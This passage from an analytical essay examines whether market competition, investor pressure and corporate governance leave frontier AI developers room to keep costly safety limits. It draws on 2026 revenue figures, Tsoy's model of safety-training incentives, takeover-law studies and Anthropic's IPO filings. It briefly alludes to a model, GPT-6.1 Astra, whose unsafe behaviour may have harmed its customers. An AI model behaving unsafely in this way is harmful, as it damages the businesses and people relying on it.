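Comparing a developer with its rival partly solves this problem, because market growth helps both. The table shows Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters are approximate because they are calculated from its reported growth rates.

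| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.6 billion | 45% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's share of total revenue rose 18 percentage points in the quarter when it was withholding Mythos Preview and in dispute with the Pentagon. Its share then hardly changed while the retention rule was in force. The OpenRouter data described earlier show a larger change, probably because total revenue also includes sales to consumers and large contracts.

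But OpenAI is a poor control. It was restricting itself in the third quarter too, and it cut prices that summer. If Anthropic's rule drove some customers away while OpenAI's delays drove away others, the two losses could cancel out in the table. Neither restriction may have mattered much, either.

Anthropic is also trying to reduce the use of Claude for distillation, and it expects its revenue from this practice to fall. According to Globes, it told investors that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue comes from companies that use Claude this way. At third-quarter sales levels, that share would be worth about $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic is therefore willing to risk a substantial sum, but it also expects to benefit, because the restriction makes it harder for competitors to catch up.

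### Why a short pause is a weak test

Customers may tolerate a restriction for a few weeks that they would not accept permanently. For example, if a restriction makes a developer's product worth 1 unit less per month than a rival's, and switching costs 5 units, a buyer who expects the restriction to last two weeks would lose only 0.5 units by staying. Switching is worthwhile only if the buyer expects the restriction to last more than five months.

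A pause in training has even less effect at first, since it doesn't change the products already on sale. In an earlier invented example, the leader's product gained 1.5 in value each month. If everything else stayed the same, a two-week pause would set it back by 0.75 in total. A permanent limit that slowed its progress by a quarter would set it back by 4.5 after one year and 9 after two. OpenAI's August pause is closer to the first case, so its strong third quarter is little evidence of what would happen to a developer that accepted a permanent limit.

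The retention rule and the Pentagon dispute are better evidence in this respect, because customers had no expected end date for either restriction. Anthropic's business customers disliked the retention rule, and the company changed it within three months, while its total revenue was still growing by almost half each quarter. That fits the earlier finding that managers tend to drop costly practices long before competition threatens the company. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic kept its limits despite the risk of much larger losses. Its managers may have treated those limits as a matter of principle, and the buyer it lost had provided little of its revenue.

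### Safety that customers will pay for

Competition can encourage safety when customers themselves suffer from unsafe behaviour, as they might have with GPT-6.1 Astra. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one provider that sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer travellers' questions. The chatbot saves each agency money, but if it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation.

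The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The agencies negotiate the fee for using the system, then decide how much extra safety training to pay for themselves, and finally compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

where *k* is the amount of safety data the agency adds and *n* is the provider's amount, including the safety the model started with. The provider's data are less relevant to travel, so *ρ* is between 0 and 1. The costs of accidents that more training could prevent depend on *b*, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces them. All other costs are in *a*.

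Let *x* be the total amount of useful safety data, *k* + *n*^*ρ*, and let each extra unit cost the agency *λ*. If *A* measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its unit cost, it wants to minimize *Ab*/*x*^*β* + *λx*. The last unit of data is just worth buying when *βAb*/*x*^(*β*+1) equals *λ*, which gives

*x* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

If the provider has already supplied more than this, the agency adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

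An agency that reduces its costs can also take business from its competitors. It counts those extra sales as a gain and ignores what the others lose, so it buys more safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. In the formula, *A* is larger than it would be for the industry as a whole by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, two agencies each aim for about 15 per cent more safety data than would maximize industry profit, and five aim for about 53 per cent more.

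But adding competitors doesn't always make each business safer. In the same example, each agency in the five-agency market aims for about 17 per cent less safety data than each agency in the two-agency market, because it sells less and so gains less from lowering its unit cost. Tsoy finds that competition pushes agencies above the level of safety data that would be most profitable for the industry, but that level falls as more agencies share the market.

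The provider's incentives are different because one improvement to its system helps every agency, so it spends more on safety when it has more customers. But it has to bargain for its share of the benefit and never receives all of it. Suppose it gets half, charges a fixed subscription and has *ρ* = 0.5. While agencies are still adding data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize industry profit. The agencies make up the shortfall, though it would have been cheaper for the provider to collect more of the data itself. If the agencies pay by the token instead, and their services become more alike, the provider spends less on safety.

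Tsoy's main model has one provider, but Tsoy considers several in an appendix. Agencies can then threaten to switch, so they pay lower fees. Tsoy argues that safety spending stays the same as long as switching is hard enough to prevent a Bertrand-style price war.

That argument seems to overlook how providers divide the customers. If two providers each serve half of the agencies, each has fewer customers who will pay for an improvement. With *ρ* = 0.5, the formula suggests that halving a provider's customers would cut its own safety data to a quarter, as long as the agencies were still adding data themselves. The agencies would again make up the difference. But if the provider had been supplying more data than the agencies would buy for themselves, its cuts could make the final product less safe.

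Open-weight models raise a similar problem. An agency that uses one can add its own safety training, but in Tsoy's model a provider does no further safety training. The final product is therefore less safe if a provider would have done more of this training than the agency does.

All these results depend on customers bearing the cost of accidents. With *β* = 1, if agencies paid only a quarter of the preventable cost, they would aim for half as much safety data. If they paid none, they would buy no safety training. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes the system less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model therefore explains why developers might compete to sell chatbots that give fewer wrong answers, but it gives much less reason to expect them to sell an agent that achieves less for its buyer in order to protect other people.

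Fines could make the buyer take some of those other people's losses into account. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for preventable accidents increase safety spending but reduce profits. Moving an existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, which the provider raises to cover the liability.

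## Whether owners and investors would let a developer use the room

A developer with loyal customers can still lose its place at the frontier if it cannot pay for its next model. Frontier developers raise money long before a model earns anything, and investors look at how fast a company is growing as well as how many customers it has kept. A design limit that slows a developer's growth may therefore leave it with less money for training, and so with a weaker next model.

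### How slower growth can use up the room

Suppose two developers each sell a product worth 100 at a price of 20. As in the first invented example, supplying a buyer costs 15 and switching costs the buyer 5, so each developer has room of 10. One of them adopts a limit that lowers its product's value to buyers by 5. Its existing customers stay, because switching would cost them as much as they would gain. New customers have no switching cost, so more of them choose the rival.

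When both developers train their next models, the one with the limited design has 10 per cent fewer customers than its rival and 10 per cent less money from investors. Assume that it falls behind by the same proportion with every later model, and that each 10 per cent shortfall makes its model worth 2 less to buyers. Its training cost per buyer stays the same, because its budget and its number of buyers fall behind at the same rate.

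| Model | Training money compared with the rival's | *V − V′* | Room | Room left after a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 90% | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| Third | 81% | −3.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 73% | −5.4 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

The developer has to cut its price a little with each model to keep its existing customers, and with the fourth model it would have to charge less than its costs.

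This example probably exaggerates the effect of a modest shortfall. Under the power law that Fogelson and colleagues used, a model from a developer with 73 per cent of its rival's compute would make only about 5 per cent more errors. But a small gap could grow if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that having AI do this work is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors may also refuse to fund a developer that is falling behind, rather than give it slightly less.

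### What managers do when shareholders cannot remove them

Investors can also pressure managers through takeovers. If a company's shares fall because its managers have given up profit, an outsider can buy the company cheaply and replace them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states made this harder by passing business combination laws. Under these laws, anyone who bought a large stake without the board's consent had to wait several years before merging with the company.

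In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used state antitakeover laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could use census data to compare factories in the same place, only some of which belonged to newly protected companies.

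Protected companies paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. In a 1999 study of the same kind of law, Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that wages rose by 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500 a year. Managers seemed to use their freedom mostly to avoid trouble, like Hicks's monopolist, rather than to build empires.

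Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether competition for customers disciplines managers who are protected from takeovers. They followed more than 10,000 US companies from 1976 to 1995 and sorted their industries by Herfindahl index. After a state passed an anti-takeover law, the return on assets of the companies it covered fell by about 0.6 percentage points on average. Most of this fall was in industries with little competition, and it was close to zero in the most competitive ones. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak.

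Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) later showed that several findings based on these laws change when researchers account for companies' other takeover defences and for court rulings of the period. The exact numbers may therefore not be reliable.

If AI follows the pattern that Giroud and Mueller found, protection from shareholders will help managers keep a costly limit only if competition for customers is weak. The strength of that competition is hard to judge in frontier AI. The market's Herfindahl index is very high, but its biggest customers can switch easily, so the index probably makes the market look less competitive than it is. Protection from takeovers also matters less to a company that has to keep asking investors for money.

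### Who controls the leading developers

Anthropic's founders have much stronger protection than the state laws gave. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors who gave up profit to keep a safety limit could defend their decision on these grounds, but the law doesn't require them to keep it.

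The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders together cast 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, although Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their share of the company at only about 10 per cent. Public shareholders who dislike a limit on its AI's aims can sell their shares, but they cannot force Anthropic to drop the limit.

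This arrangement protects whatever the founders decide, including a decision to abandon a limit. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10 per cent fall would cost them about $15 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, though a higher price would still give them more to donate.

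A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that sells ChatGPT. At the time, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of that corporation and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

An earlier version of this arrangement broke down in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had full legal authority but still lost to employees whom a wealthy company was ready to hire. The dispute was not about a design limit, but a board that imposed an unpopular one could face the same threat.

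Google and Meta depend less on investors because advertising pays for much of their AI. Their founders also control them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. At Meta, according to The New Republic, Mark Zuckerberg has 60.4 per cent of the votes but a 13.4 per cent economic stake.

These two companies could probably afford a limited design for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. They could also use their advertising revenue to sell an unrestricted product at a loss, which would leave other developers less room for limited designs. But even Google wants outside capital. In June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described as a threat to Anthropic's lead.

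Founder control can also remove pressure for safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. For years, Meta had resisted shareholders who wanted more caution than its managers did and had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings.

### What Anthropic has to pay for

Founders who control the shareholder vote still need revenue. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Wang and Soni (2026) add in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new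 models inherent to staying at the frontier.

Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose most of its revenue if it skipped a release, despite the 80 per cent figure. Much of a new model's use may come from customers of the previous one, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and without the new model they would presumably have kept using the old one. But customers who upgrade this quickly would also soon notice if a rival's new model were better.

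Anthropic earns a wide margin on its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. After also paying partner fees and marketing costs, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic may have to spend that margin to survive, so it may not be slack. Most of its computing budget goes on training, research and internal use. Computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, almost half of revenue, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that without enough computing power it might be unable to train competitive models.

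Anthropic has also signed contracts for much of its future spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that if Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference, and that similar terms apply to Amazon. Its amended filing of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Earlier press totals were lower, mostly because they counted different things.

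| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements to rent chips and servers, without cancellable or planned contracts | TechCentral.ie |
| $475 billion | Agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of them non-cancellable | The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, about 80 per cent of it fixed | CNA |
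| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| About $800 billion | The outlet's own sum of contracts for chips | Tom's Hardware |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, some of which run to 2045 | Observer |

The payments in the largest total are spread over almost two decades, so the total is less daunting than it looks next to Anthropic's revenue. About $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to the German article *Anthropic-IPO*. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected to raise another $84.6 billion by selling shares, if they sold at the midpoint of its first price range. That leaves about $236 billion to find over four and a quarter years, or $55 billion a year.

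Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It also has to pay its staff and the partners that resell its models, so it would probably run short of money if revenue stopped growing. But it could meet these commitments with much slower growth than it has had. A limit that slowed its growth might therefore be affordable for several years, while one that reduced its revenue would soon leave it short of money. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has promised to buy, which would leave it less margin for error.

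Some of the contracts leave Anthropic more freedom. CNA reports that an agreement with xAI for up to $84.5 billion of computing was largely cancellable with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts. A developer therefore saves money by committing early, before it knows how customers will react to a limit.

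Under one of its financing agreements, Anthropic would pay more to borrow if its revenue fell short. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, again relaying Fortune, reports that Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate is normally 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and the debt may convert into shares at 85 per cent of their market price. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A limit that cost Anthropic enough revenue to miss those conditions would therefore also leave it with less money for its next model.

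### How investors reacted to slower growth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, making it the first frontier AI company to list publicly. The offer price was $83 a share, and the shares closed at $97.17 that day. The offering raised $81.3 billion for the company and some existing shareholders, and a private sale to suppliers and partners such as Nvidia and Google raised another $26 billion.

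Investors had become more cautious before the IPO. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. They lowered them again in November, when technology shares fell generally. The October cut is more informative about the cost of a limit, because it followed news of Anthropic's slower third quarter. Anthropic's revenue was still growing very fast by ordinary standards, but investors took at least a quarter off their highest estimate.

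The $2 trillion estimate rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS. If a limit reduced that revenue by a quarter, Anthropic would still take in about $146 billion, more than twice its third-quarter pace. It could probably pay its bills, but investors who had bought shares because of the forecast would be disappointed.

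A lower valuation may cost the company less than it costs those shareholders. If a company worth *W* raises an amount *R* by issuing new shares, the new investors own

*R* / (*W* + *R*)

of it afterwards. To raise $80 billion, Anthropic would have to give up 3.8 per cent of the company at a valuation of $2 trillion and 6.8 per cent at $1.1 trillion. The founders' votes would not change, because their special share carries 50.1 per cent however many others Anthropic issues. Raising $500 billion would be harder, since it would take 20 per cent of the company at the higher valuation and 31 per cent at the lower one. Selection through capital is therefore strongest when a developer needs a lot of money compared with what investors think it is worth.

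Disappointed shareholders can sell, and a falling price hurts employees whose pay includes shares, some of whom might leave for a rival. Index-tracking funds would not react this way, because they hold a company for as long as it stays in the index. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that such funds will buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

It is unclear whether investors would treat a design limit as a cost. Anthropic told them it believes the market will reward reliable and safe systems, but Wang and Soni report that it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research on safety work. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch for both unsafe models that damage customers' trust and safeguards that slow releases or limit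 what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor who took that advice might welcome a limit that protected customers from accidents but object to one that mainly protected other people.

### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

Nine months before the listing, Anthropic gave up its clearest promise to accept such costs. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it pledged never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Memorandum, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic would now pause only if it both led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe, and that independent evaluators thought this condition much harder to meet. The new policy relies more on published, nonbinding safety goals and on regular risk reports.

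Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. The policy's reasoning is that a developer that pauses alone lets others take the lead. This resembles the version of *Racing to the Precipice* in which everyone's capability is public and the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A developer in second place would therefore have no room to pause.

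Critics think commercial pressure explains the change better. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge. It raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the month it dropped the pledge.

The timing fits the critics' explanation, but it doesn't show that any investor asked for the change. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a developer that lets its competitors pull ahead will usually find it harder to raise money. In either case, the change went ahead even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust had existed since 2023.

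Anthropic has since said, in a June 2026 report, that it would pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models more slowly, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that Amodei's call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, for which present safeguards would be too weak. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone.

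That February, Anthropic still kept the two bans that the Pentagon objected to, and it lost a customer as a result. A pause could have made it lose its place at the frontier. Its founders seem more willing to lose revenue than to fall behind in capability, so they might accept a bounded-aim design that some buyers dislike, provided that the limit applied only to the product on sale and did not slow the training of the next model.
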